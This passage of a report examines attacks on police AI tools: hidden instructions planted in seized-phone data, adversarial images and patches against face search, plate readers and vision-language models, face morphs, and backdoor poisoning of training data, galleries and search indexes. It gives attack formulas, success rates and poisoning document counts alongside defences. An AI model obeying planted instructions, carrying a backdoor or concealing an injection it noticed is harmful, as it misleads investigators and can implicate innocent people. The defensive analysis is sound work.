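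Requiring a person to approve each action works badly when there are many. The program that Breitinger and colleagues used to run their models requires permission before every tool call by default, but also lets the user allow them all with a single click. An examiner who has approved 200 harmless file reads is likely to click it. Approvals work better if the software requires them only for the rare actions that matter, such as sending data outside or writing to the case record.

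An agency can also test its own setup before each use. Breitinger and colleagues propose planting a known, harmless instruction and checking whether the model obeys it. The setup isn't fit for real evidence if the model obeys, and passing the test shows only that this particular instruction failed.

### What an examiner can notice

An examiner who reads only the summary of a filing won't see instructions hidden in the filing itself. This limits the protection offered by human review of the results, which vendors often cite in answer to these concerns. In the Connecticut case, a person found the hidden text because they were reading the filing and noticed odd white space.

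Review works fairly well against false statements if the summary links each statement to its source. If the summary puts the suspect in another city, the examiner can open the message behind that claim and check it against the phone's location data. This catches claims the model invented and gives the examiner a chance to question claims the suspect planted. But people tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work, a habit known as automation bias.

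A summary may give no warning that hidden instructions have altered it. ReversingLabs reports that the security company Forcepoint planted false figures in emails and had a model summarise them. The summaries included the figures but didn't mention the planted instructions. Even a model that resists an attack may not mention it. When 404 Media gave ChatGPT Elliott's motion and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against him. It reported noticing and ignoring the hidden text only after the reporters asked about prompt injection. Police tools should flag hidden instructions every time, because an instruction to an AI on a suspect's phone may be evidence that the suspect tried to obstruct the investigation. People who use chatbots also keep harmless prompts on their phones, so a detective would have to read each one in context.

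An omission is much harder to catch. If the model leaves out the message about the gun, the summary has no statement to check or link to open, and it looks the same as an accurate summary of a phone with no such message. The examiner would have to find the message some other way, and he has no particular reason to look for it.

Reading a random sample of the messages that the model dismissed can show whether it makes mistakes regularly, but will probably miss a few omissions chosen by the suspect. If the examiner reads 500 of 40,000 dismissed messages, the chance that the sample includes one particular message is 1.25 percent. Even if the attack hid 20 messages, he would have only about a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one.

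Ordinary keyword search is more useful here because it uses fixed rules and can't follow instructions hidden in a message. The examiner can search for weapons, names and places separately and read every match that the model left out, though some searches will miss slang and coded language. An agency could also have the model label each message in a separate request, so that an instruction in one message couldn't affect the label of another. The suspect would then have to add instructions to every message he wanted to hide, which would make the instructions easier to spot. This takes more computing time, and the model loses the surrounding conversation, which it often needs to interpret a short reply.

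The software should also keep its own list of every item on the phone and record whether the model received each one in full. That list would show if the model never opened a file or a document was cut off halfway, but not if the model read a message and then left it out on the suspect's instructions.

If the defence receives a full copy of the phone data, its lawyers can search for messages that help their client, including any that the police summary omitted because of planted text. They have no reason to tell the police about omitted messages that incriminate him, such as one in which he bought the gun.

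## Deceiving face search, plate readers and image analysis

The phone in the shooting case also holds a photograph of the suspect beside an unknown man. Whoever made the file could have altered it slightly so that face search returns the wrong people, while still looking ordinary to a detective. This attack is called evasion, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Unlike the planted messages, it contains no words for anyone to find and question.

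### How a small change alters the answer

Let x be an image, stored as a list of numbers that give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, and let f be the trained model. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. (Differential privacy uses the same letter for something unrelated.) Researchers often measure this size as the largest change to any single number in the image. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 means that no number changes by more than 8 steps, a difference a viewer may not notice.

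An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate a suitable d. When developers train a model, their software works out how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter. This set of responses is called a gradient. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the gradient for the pixels instead, which tells him whether brightening or darkening each one would increase the error. He then moves every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. If L is the error and y the correct answer, the simplest version is

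d = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)),

where "sign" keeps the direction of each response and ignores its strength. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and trims d whenever it exceeds the limit.

Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A face cropped to 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 brightness values, and the attacker's changes all push the model's score the same way, so their effects add up. Random noise raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, so most of its effect cancels out.

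### Attacking a model without a copy of it

A police force runs its face recogniser on its own or its supplier's servers, so a suspect usually can't calculate the gradient. If he can send the model pictures and see similarity scores, he can try many small changes and keep the ones that help. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, needed about 10,000 queries to build an attack this way. That would take more than eight hours at 20 queries a minute, the limit they cite for free accounts on one cloud service, or 17 minutes at the paid rate of 10 a second.

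A suspect shouldn't be able to query a police system, and an examiner who ran thousands of searches on one face would stand out in the log. An attacker is therefore more likely to build the attack on a public model and hope that it also works on the police one, which researchers call transfer.

Attacks transfer from one model to another because models trained on similar pictures for similar tasks come to rely on similar features. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives some visible evidence of this. The researchers adjusted random pixels until public models gave the image nearly the same embedding as the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", and a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared. They conclude that the changes encode concepts that many models share, rather than one model's quirks.

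Transfer requires a larger change, however. At ε = 4/255, the attack almost never made commercial models name the chosen celebrity instead of the one pictured. It often did at 8/255, and more often still at 16/255, where viewers are also more likely to notice the pattern.

### Hiding and impersonation

*Adversarial Camouflage* distinguishes two aims, dodging and impersonation. Dodging means lowering the similarity between a person's face and his own photograph in the gallery until the system no longer reports a match. Impersonation means raising his similarity to someone else's photograph until the system reports a match. Dodging is generally easier because any incorrect result is enough.

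A face search system's match threshold affects how easily someone can hide from it. *StyleAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for face recognition, gives the example of a threshold that wrongly accepts one stranger in 100. That might be tolerable when comparing two photographs, but a search of a million faces would return about 10,000 strangers. Police searches therefore need a much stricter threshold or a short list of the best matches. Both protect innocent people, but they also let an attacker avoid being found with a smaller drop in his similarity score.

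A man who hides from face search can deprive detectives of their only lead, and they may wrongly conclude that he isn't in the gallery. Hiding can also harm strangers, because if the software always returns a fixed number of candidates and he drops off the list, somebody else takes his place. *Ghost Attack* (2026) tested pictures in which two faces had been mixed optically before the camera recorded them. Recognisers matched these pictures to a third, uninvolved person up to 25 percent of the time.

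Someone who wants to frame another person needs that person's photograph to be in the gallery. In New York this means someone with an arrest or parole photograph, and detectives may find such a person easy to suspect. (An attacker who could add a false entry to the gallery wouldn't have this problem.)

Human examiners protect better against impersonation than against people hiding from a search. Changes that fool only the software don't make two people look alike to a human, so a careful examiner should reject the false candidate. When someone is hiding, the software may never show the examiner the right photograph. Examiners also make mistakes, as when police arrested Alvi Choudhury after officers had compared the faces themselves.

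### From an image file to a camera

An attacker can change every pixel of a digital file, but in front of a camera he controls only what he wears or carries. The pattern also has to work in changing light and at different distances and angles. Physical attacks therefore tend to use a conspicuous pattern on a small area. Researchers have tried stickers, glasses, make-up, printed masks and projected light, but *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that make-up attacks have been hard to transfer to real conditions.

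Kaznacheev and colleagues designed a printed patch using the face recogniser ArcFace, then tested it on ArcFace and on FaceNet, an older model they had not used in the design. Ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera for a minute at a time, indoors and in daylight. The system searched for each of them among their own reference photographs and a public set of other faces.

The patch worked better on FaceNet than on ArcFace, but this is weak evidence of transfer because FaceNet was much easier to fool. Unoptimised control patches fooled FaceNet in up to 68.2 percent of digital comparisons and ArcFace in at most 6 percent. The ArcFace result is therefore more informative for a force with a modern system.

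ArcFace still ranked the right person first in about a third of the video frames, and a minute of video has more than a thousand frames. If a live system raises an alert after one good match, the patch might not hide anyone. An investigator with only one blurred image has fewer chances of a match. The right person may also remain on the candidate list without being ranked first, which didn't count as a success for the system in the experiment.

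Patterned clothing attacks an earlier step, in which software finds the people in a picture before trying to identify them. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu and colleagues (2020) printed a pattern on a shirt to make the YOLOv2 detector miss the wearer. Developers have since replaced that detector several times. A person watching the video would still see the wearer, so clothing like this could matter most where software searches recordings that nobody watches.

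*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) presents a live demonstration in which a pattern on a phone screen stopped a face-recognition camera used for access control from recognising authorised users, who were cooperating with it. Someone who held a lit phone near their face in the street might avoid recognition by the software but draw the attention of police.

### Plate readers

A false plate reading can make the record show a car in the wrong place or omit it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested a printed border that left the plate itself uncovered. They designed it for one car and one open-source reader, and had full access to the reader's models. The border cost less than 100 dollars, and commercial AI assistants wrote all the code. They argue that the border is legal in Texas, in which case police there couldn't simply fine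 drivers who used it.

The table compares these experiments on altered files and in front of real cameras.

| Attack | Researchers | What the figures measure | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face patch, ArcFace | Kaznacheev and colleagues | Digital: pairs that no longer match. Physical: frames misidentified | 80.7% | 63–66% |
| Face patch, FaceNet | Kaznacheev and colleagues | The same | 86.4% | 92–96% |
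| Patterned shirt, YOLOv2 | Xu and colleagues | Wearer not detected | 74% | 57% |
| Plate border, hiding | Kalidasu and Ganapathy | Fall in correct readings | 72.5% | 49.2% |
| Plate border, impersonation | Kalidasu and Ganapathy | Reader returns the chosen number | 15.9% | 13.8% |

Attacks are usually less effective in the physical world than in digital tests. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two figures for faces measure different things, and some of the physical tests on plates used a larger detection model than the digital tests did.

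The plate border reduced correct readings by 60 percent in full sun but increased them by 35 percent at night with a camera flash, probably because it helped the software locate the plate. Many police readers use infrared lamps at night, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy left tests with infrared cameras for later work. They also do not claim that the border would work on another car, plate or reader.

Impersonation succeeded in about one reading in seven, and the chosen number differed from the real one by only two characters. An innocent driver with a similar plate could still have trouble, as the Colorado drivers did when software confused a zero with the letter O. An earlier attack that Kalidasu and Ganapathy cite succeeded 91.4 percent of the time in physical tests, but it required an electronic device on the car, which they consider illegal in Texas. Its designers hadn't tested it in difficult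 lighting.

Police can protect against this fairly easily. If the plate reader stores the photograph, an officer can check the plate in it before stopping anyone. An investigator looking for a car can include plates that differ by one or two characters, or search by the car's colour and model. Repeated sightings also help. If a border made each reading fail half the time, independently of the others, a car passing five cameras would escape all five about 3 percent of the time, though in practice the same bad light might affect every camera. None of these measures helps if someone uses flaws in a camera's firmware to alter the stored photograph.

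### Morphed faces

A face morph is a photograph that blends two people so that either can pass as its subject. Both people may be able to use a passport that contains the morph. Software for making morphs is widely available and takes little skill to use. Ngan and Grother (2025) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that morphs are considerably harder for a human to detect when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

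A simplified calculation shows why recognisers accept morphs. If the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0. A morph embedding exactly halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to each is cos 45°, or about 0.71. Two photographs of the same person, taken years apart in different light, may score no higher than that. A system with a threshold low enough to match those photographs will often accept the morph too.

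This may explain why better recognisers haven't solved the problem. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results that Mei Ngan of NIST presented at a 2026 workshop. Over seven years, leading developers' recognisers had become much better at matching ordinary photographs but hardly less vulnerable to morphs.

Detection software has improved more. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending, such as odd textures around the eyes. Ngan and Grother found that these detectors often perform very badly on morphs made by methods they weren't trained on. A two-image detector compares the suspected morph with a photograph known to be genuine, and its accuracy is more consistent across morphing methods.

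NIST (2022) tested detectors on 323 handmade morphs, with each detector set to flag 1 percent of genuine photographs by mistake. The detectors listed from September 2019 missed every morph. By 2022 the best two-image detector missed 35.7 percent, although the runner-up missed more than 95 percent. At the workshop, Ngan said a leading two-image detector now misses about 28 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The morphs may have been different, so it is unclear how much detection has improved since the 2022 test.

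*FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing evaluation, summarizes its results at a stricter setting, which allows a detector to wrongly flag only 0.3 percent of genuine photographs (January 2026, the latest report found). False alarms matter because morphs are probably rare. If 10 of 10,000 photographs were morphs, a detector with Ngan's figures would catch about seven of them and also flag 100 genuine ones. More than nine flags in ten would be wrong, so an agency should treat a flag as a reason to check a photograph, never as evidence of fraud. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

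Police galleries of arrest photographs should contain few morphs, because officers take the pictures. The risk is greater when a force searches passport or licence photographs that people supplied themselves. If two people share a passport and one of them robs a shop, a search may lead detectives to the other, and they can't tell from the passport photograph which of the two the shop's camera recorded. Police who have either person in custody can take a new picture and use a two-image detector to compare it with the passport photograph.

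The mixed faces in *Ghost Attack* rarely matched both of the people they combined, so they weren't true morphs. Morph detectors still missed 16 to 61 percent of them. A detector's score on digital morphs therefore may not predict its score on faces mixed in front of the camera.

### Language models that judge pictures

Police tools increasingly use vision-language models, which are language models that accept images, to describe photographs and answer questions about them. In a May 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues altered pictures to match a target's embedding in public models, limiting the changes to ε = 8/255 in most tests. They then sent the altered pictures to commercial vision-language models whose workings they couldn't see.

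For the identity test, they took photographs of ten celebrities and altered each so that its embedding resembled that of each of the other nine in turn, making 90 pictures. In a separate test, they altered eight photographs of real historical events, including the Moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news". They then asked each model five times whether each event was real.

| Model | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person | Called a real event fake |
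|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% | 47.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% | Not listed |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | Not listed | Not listed | 100% |
| GPT 5.4 | Excluded | Excluded | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Excluded | Excluded | 37.5% |

The identity results confirm that it is easier to hide a person than to make him look like someone in particular. They are less relevant to police face search, because these models recognise celebrities from training rather than searching a gallery of arrest photographs. Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the identity test because both refuse to identify people in pictures. But the models didn't always refuse. When the researchers altered a screenshot of an article about a Korean actor's death, both named Elon Musk, although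 the article gave the actor's name.

When researchers showed Claude, Grok and ChatGPT a picture of a woman and an altered copy of it, each answered that the pictures showed two different people. A detective who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a face match could therefore get a confident wrong answer. All three models answered correctly when asked which picture had been manipulated, so it helps to ask that question first.

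The test on historical photographs shows that an attacker could make genuine evidence look fake. If a suspect altered pictures on his own phone this way, a model might tell the detective to disregard them. The test used only eight photographs and didn't cover making fabricated pictures look real. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested and may respond differently.

Detectors of synthetic media can be made to pass fakes as real. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) tested a detector with an AUC of 0.95 at telling fakes from real pictures, where guessing gives 0.5. They altered the fakes without access to the detector, and its AUC fell to 0.22, which means it was more likely to suspect the real picture than the fake. Both detectors and fakes have changed a great deal since 2020, so the exact figures are out of date,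 but a police laboratory should still not accept a detector's verdict as proof that a picture is genuine.

Zhang and colleagues also altered ten explicit photographs so that their embeddings resembled those of toy pictures, producing 100 versions. Two commercial detectors that had flagged all the originals classed the altered versions as neutral. Investigators use similar classifiers to find illegal images among the thousands on a seized computer. These images suit an attacker well because he can edit his own files directly, and the changes don't have to survive being captured by a camera. The digital success rates therefore apply to seized devices, and the physical rates to street cameras.

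Pictures with prominent text were harder to manipulate, since these models read text well. Zhang and colleagues had to raise ε to 32/255 to mislead them about a medicine box. Screenshots of conversations may therefore resist such attacks better than photographs of people. A detective can also ask the model to describe a picture in detail before judging it. In one test, Grok justified choosing worn-out, unbranded shoes by citing Air Jordan styling, which would have alerted anyone looking at the shoes.

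### Making models harder to fool

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the correct answers for the altered pictures. They choose the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training pictures, of

max L(f_θ(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The model therefore learns from the worst change the developers can find within the limit. Madry and colleagues (2018) tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their larger model's accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5 to 45.8 percent, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. Almost every picture the police search is unaltered, so a comparable loss in face search would put more innocent people on candidate lists to protect against an attack that may be rare.

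Zhang and colleagues add that the method requires a lot of computation for large models and protects poorly against types of change not included in training. A model trained to resist faint noise may still fail against glasses or make-up. StyleAT is designed to resist changes to meaningful features, such as make-up and pose, while preserving accuracy on clean pictures. However, it assumes that the attacker works only digitally and does not cover accessories worn in front of a camera.

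Many other defences have failed against adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 review in which Tramèr and others broke all thirteen defences they examined. A supplier's claim that its product withstood published attacks is therefore weak evidence unless someone who knew how the defence worked also tried to defeat it.

Presentation-attack detection checks whether a camera is capturing a live, uncovered face or a mask, photograph or screen. It may use depth sensors, infrared light or signs of movement. It suits a border gate or an officer's handheld scanner, where the person stands close and an official can ask them to remove a face covering. It is much less effective on a still image from a shop's camera. *Adversarial Camouflage* also describes a printed three-dimensional face covering that can evade both face recognition and presentation-attack detection.

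An agency can also run each picture through several recognisers from different developers, but it has to decide how to combine the results. Following up a candidate that any model returns makes hiding harder but produces more innocent candidates, while requiring every model to agree has the opposite effects. Suppose a disguise defeats each of two models 65 percent of the time. It would defeat both about 42 percent of the time if their failures were independent, but still 65 percent if it transferred perfectly from one to the other. An agency would need to measure how often disguises transfer between its own models, since two products may share training data or even the same underlying recogniser.

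### What a robustness certificate covers

Some methods guarantee mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the share of copies that produce each answer by much.

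Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and pB an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two bell-curve values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. R measures the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every brightness value. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

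That radius is tiny for a photograph. If an attacker changes all 37,632 values of a small face picture by the same amount, the length of the total change is about 194 times that amount, so the certificate covers a uniform change of about 0.006, or 1.5 steps out of 255. A change of 8 steps to every value, the limit in most of Zhang's tests, would be about five times too long. Even turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

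A mask or a pair of glasses changes hundreds or thousands of pixels by large amounts. Darkening a whole picture by a tenth of the brightness range, as bad lighting can do without any attack, is a change of length about 19, or 17 times the certified radius. A morph resembles two people, so it has no single correct answer for a certificate to protect. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right. If the model matches an innocent man to a blurred still, the certificate only means that small changes to the image won't correct the mistake.

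The values in this example are also optimistic. Noise with σ = 0.5 would obscure so much of a face that few recognisers would give the same answer for 99 percent of the noisy copies. The software can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture. That might be practical for one important probe image, but hardly for every face that passes a street camera. A buyer should ask which changes a certificate covers and how many of the force's own pictures qualify for one.

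### What suspects are known to do

There is less documented use of these attacks by suspects than the laboratory evidence suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that adversarial examples have largely remained an academic curiosity for more than a decade, with little effect on real-world security. They add that simpler methods often achieve the same ends. A man can hide his face from a camera with a hood, and a driver can fit a stolen plate, without knowing which software the police use.

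Morphs are the main exception. Ngan and Grother cite cases found through ordinary border and immigration checks, but they describe the overall number as unknown and hard to measure without detection software. Until recently, the software officials used caught very few morphs.

Successful hiding is even harder to count, because a search that misses a disguised person looks the same as a search for someone who was never in the gallery. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's use of AI assistants suggests that lack of skill will stop fewer people in future. An agency could rerun unsolved searches on a different recogniser, where the law lets it keep the pictures, and have an examiner look closely at any probe image on which the two recognisers disagree. Most disagreements will come from blur, age or poor light, but a deliberate disguise would also show up as a disagreement.

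## Corrupting training data, watchlists and model updates

Poisoning means corrupting the gallery behind a face search or the data used to train a model. It can influence every later case that relies on that gallery or model, whereas an altered photograph or planted message usually affects only the case in which it appears. The poisoning may be complete long before detectives open the case the attacker wants to influence.

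Poisoning during training works because a model learns from false examples in the same way as from true ones. Let D be the genuine training data and P a small set of examples from the attacker. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

L(θ; D ∪ P),

the model's total error on both sets together. The attacker can't set θ directly, but he can choose P so that the trained model f gives the answer he wants on certain inputs. In a backdoor, those inputs contain a trigger t:

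f(x) = the normal answer, while f(x + t) = the attacker's answer.

The trigger could be a rare word, a pattern in a photograph or a type of folder name. Genuine examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link.

Poisoning a gallery or document index does not involve training a model. A false entry takes effect as soon as the software indexes it and remains effective until someone deletes it.

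### Who can write to a police model

A model used by police or courts usually starts as a vendor's general model. The vendor or the agency may fine-tune it on local records, connect it to a gallery or index, collect corrections from its users and install updates. If the operator keeps fine-tuning on data from daily use, as Kiribuchi and colleagues assume, a suspect's words could pass from a case file into the next version of the model.

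| Point in the supply line | Who can write to it | What a corrupted entry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's base model | Anyone who posts text or pictures the vendor collects; the vendor's staff and suppliers | Plant a backdoor in every product built on the model |
| Fine-tuning on local data | Officers, contractors and anyone whose words reach the case files | Make the model mishandle a chosen name or phrase |
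| User feedback | Any officer who can rate or correct an answer | Reward wrong answers on a chosen subject |
| Face gallery or watchlist | Custody staff, administrators and partner agencies | Send detectives to the wrong person, or hide the right one |
| Crime reports behind a forecast | Officers and the public | Move patrols or change which cases get attention |
| Document index | Investigators, lawyers, suspects and people who send tips | Change the answer to a question about a case |
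| Updates | The vendor, its hosting company and anyone who breaks into either | Replace the whole model |

### Poisoning the vendor's model

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for data science and AI).

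The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the attack still worked with about 20 times as much clean text.

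Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour that a detective would notice immediately. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. A police force therefore can't use the figure of 250 to estimate how many documents it would take to make its case-file assistant protect a suspect.

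A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), addressed two of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger called for a certain command, and all later training used clean data. When the trigger was a folder path containing a company's name, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test requests. A model with 600 million parameters did so on 13.1 percent. A user's own request can contain this trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything later. A force's folder names or case-number format might work the same way, though nobody appears to have tested that.

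The harmful command required poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, far more than the gibberish required. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced the attack's success rate from 20 percent of requests to 1.4 percent, based on a single training run at each level.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing this through website comments. In a large public web archive, 3.4 percent of pages had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of simulated comments, and 5.5 percent of those survived the usual filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13 percent chance of success for each random page tried. To place 250 documents,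 an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,300 would have a comment section. That is feasible with automated posting. Placing 500,000 documents would take over 12 million posted comments, and each comment is much shorter than a typical document.

Hu's agents kept more of the backdoor as they got larger, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to favour one company over another. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the planted preference and the largest ones under 15 percent. The experiments differ in the behaviour planted and in the later training, so neither trend is a safe guide to a commercial model many times larger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) instead measured how much poisoned text damages a model's performance on clean text, and found that the damage depends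 on model size and how far training has progressed. The near-constant document count found for triggers is therefore not a general law of poisoning.

Image models have a similar weakness because some image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored pictures. Someone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01 percent of one such dataset, LAION-400M, would cost about $60. That share is about 40,000 pictures.

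A foreign intelligence service might find it worthwhile to poison a vendor's model, but the investigating agency's own data is a much easier target for someone interested in a single case.

### Fine-tuning and feedback

Fine-tuning sets are small, and an insider or contractor may be able to edit them directly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2 percent) made the attack succeed on more than 90 percent of requests containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the success rate stayed near zero.

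A larger fine-tuning set may not protect much against poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. No published test has used a report-drafting or evidence-sorting model. An insider could probably teach such a model to label messages about a certain gang as unimportant, but this is an inference from experiments on other models.

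Attackers can also corrupt a model through feedback. Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes an attack that marks the worse answer as better whenever the trigger appears. If the vendor of a police tool trained on officers' ratings, an officer who kept approving bad summaries of one informant's reports would have much the same influence.

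Later clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. In the experiment with 90 poisoned examples, a round of clean preference training disabled it. The same kind of training barely changed Hu's backdoor, which went from 92.0 to 91.3 percent. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents an attack on vision models in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. A force that tests a vendor's vision model and then fine-tunes it should therefore test it again.

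### False entries in a face gallery

*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) describes the simplest way to poison a gallery, which is to store one person's photograph under another person's name. If someone had done this with a photograph of the unknown man in the shooting case, face search would return an excellent match under someone else's name. An examiner comparing the pictures would confirm the match, because both show the same man. Human review is therefore weaker here than against an altered probe image, where a careful examiner can see that the two faces differ.

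A harmful entry can also be accurate. An officer who adds a former partner to a live watchlist under her real name would get an alert each time she passed a camera. Deleting an entry hides a person from searches, which will still run normally and may return other candidates.

People outside the police have less influence over a gallery of arrest photographs. *LowKey* (2021) offers a filter that people can apply to their pictures before posting them, to stop face-search companies that collect pictures from the web from matching them to later camera images. The filter wouldn't help someone whose picture the police took. *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, notes that unaltered photographs already in the gallery make this approach harder. Passport and licence photographs supplied by the public are easier to corrupt, as face morphs show.

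Software can look for mislabelled pictures by checking whether each one resembles the others under the same name. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) uses this check to clean a public set of face images. It averages the embeddings of each person's pictures and flags any picture whose embedding is too far from that average.

A simplified calculation shows where this works. Suppose a record has two genuine photographs with identical embeddings and one of a stranger, whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. The cosine similarity to the average is 0.89 for each genuine photograph and 0.45 for the stranger's, so the stranger's stands out. If the stranger's photograph is replaced by a morph halfway between the two people, the morph scores 0.86 and the genuine photographs score 0.97. Ordinary differences in age or lighting could easily hide that gap. With only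 two photographs, both are equally far from their average, so the comparison can't identify the wrong one. Many people in an arrest gallery may have only one photograph, which leaves nothing to compare.

### False reports and crime forecasts

Some police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen or to rank reports by priority. Much of the data comes from crime reports and tips sent in by the public, so an attacker could corrupt it by submitting false ones, without breaking into any system.

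Suppose police use a forecast that sends patrols to the 20 city squares with the most burglary reports in the past month. A gang works in the square ranked 18th, which has 10 reports, and the next three squares have eight each. Three false reports in each of those three squares would raise them to 11 and push the gang's square down to 21st, off the patrol list. If the city receives 3,000 reports a month, those nine would be 0.3 percent of the total. Extra patrols might record more crime in the newly listed square, which would keep it on the list after the false reports stopped.

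No published study appears to have measured such an attack on a police forecast, so the evidence comes from other fields. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues corrupted the training data of linear regression models, which predict a number from several weighted factors, in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). They used health, loan and property data, and one of their attacks required little knowledge of how the model was trained. A triage score that learns its weights from past cases could have the same weakness. The formula that New Jersey judges use has fixed weights, so false training examples can't change them.

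Anonymous reporting makes false data harder to filter. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes the weakness of crowd-sensing systems, which combine readings from many volunteers, to a lack of control over who contributes. It also describes an attack that improves by learning from the system's announced results. A published crime map might give a gang similar feedback. Checking the identity of everyone who submits a report would make false reports easier to filter, but it would discourage frightened witnesses from coming forward.

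*Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009) uses attack logs shared by many contributors to forecast which internet addresses will attack which networks. It argues that combining several prediction methods makes poisoning harder, because fake reports must agree in both source and timing to affect one of the methods, and that evading the combined forecast limits the damage an attacker can do. A police force could likewise compare burglary reports with insurance claims or repeat calls from the same address, since a fake burglary is easy to phone in but harder to support with other evidence.

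### False documents in a search index

A false document can change a case-file assistant's answer even if it contains no instructions to the model. In the shooting case, someone could add a note claiming that the laboratory had corrected the suspect's location. If a detective asked where the suspect was that night, the search might retrieve the note and the model might repeat the claim.

To succeed, the attacker must get a planted document retrieved and then get the model to rely on it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted document resembling the question can displace genuine evidence before the model reads anything. The attacker has to guess the question, but some questions are easy to guess, such as where a suspect was at a certain time.

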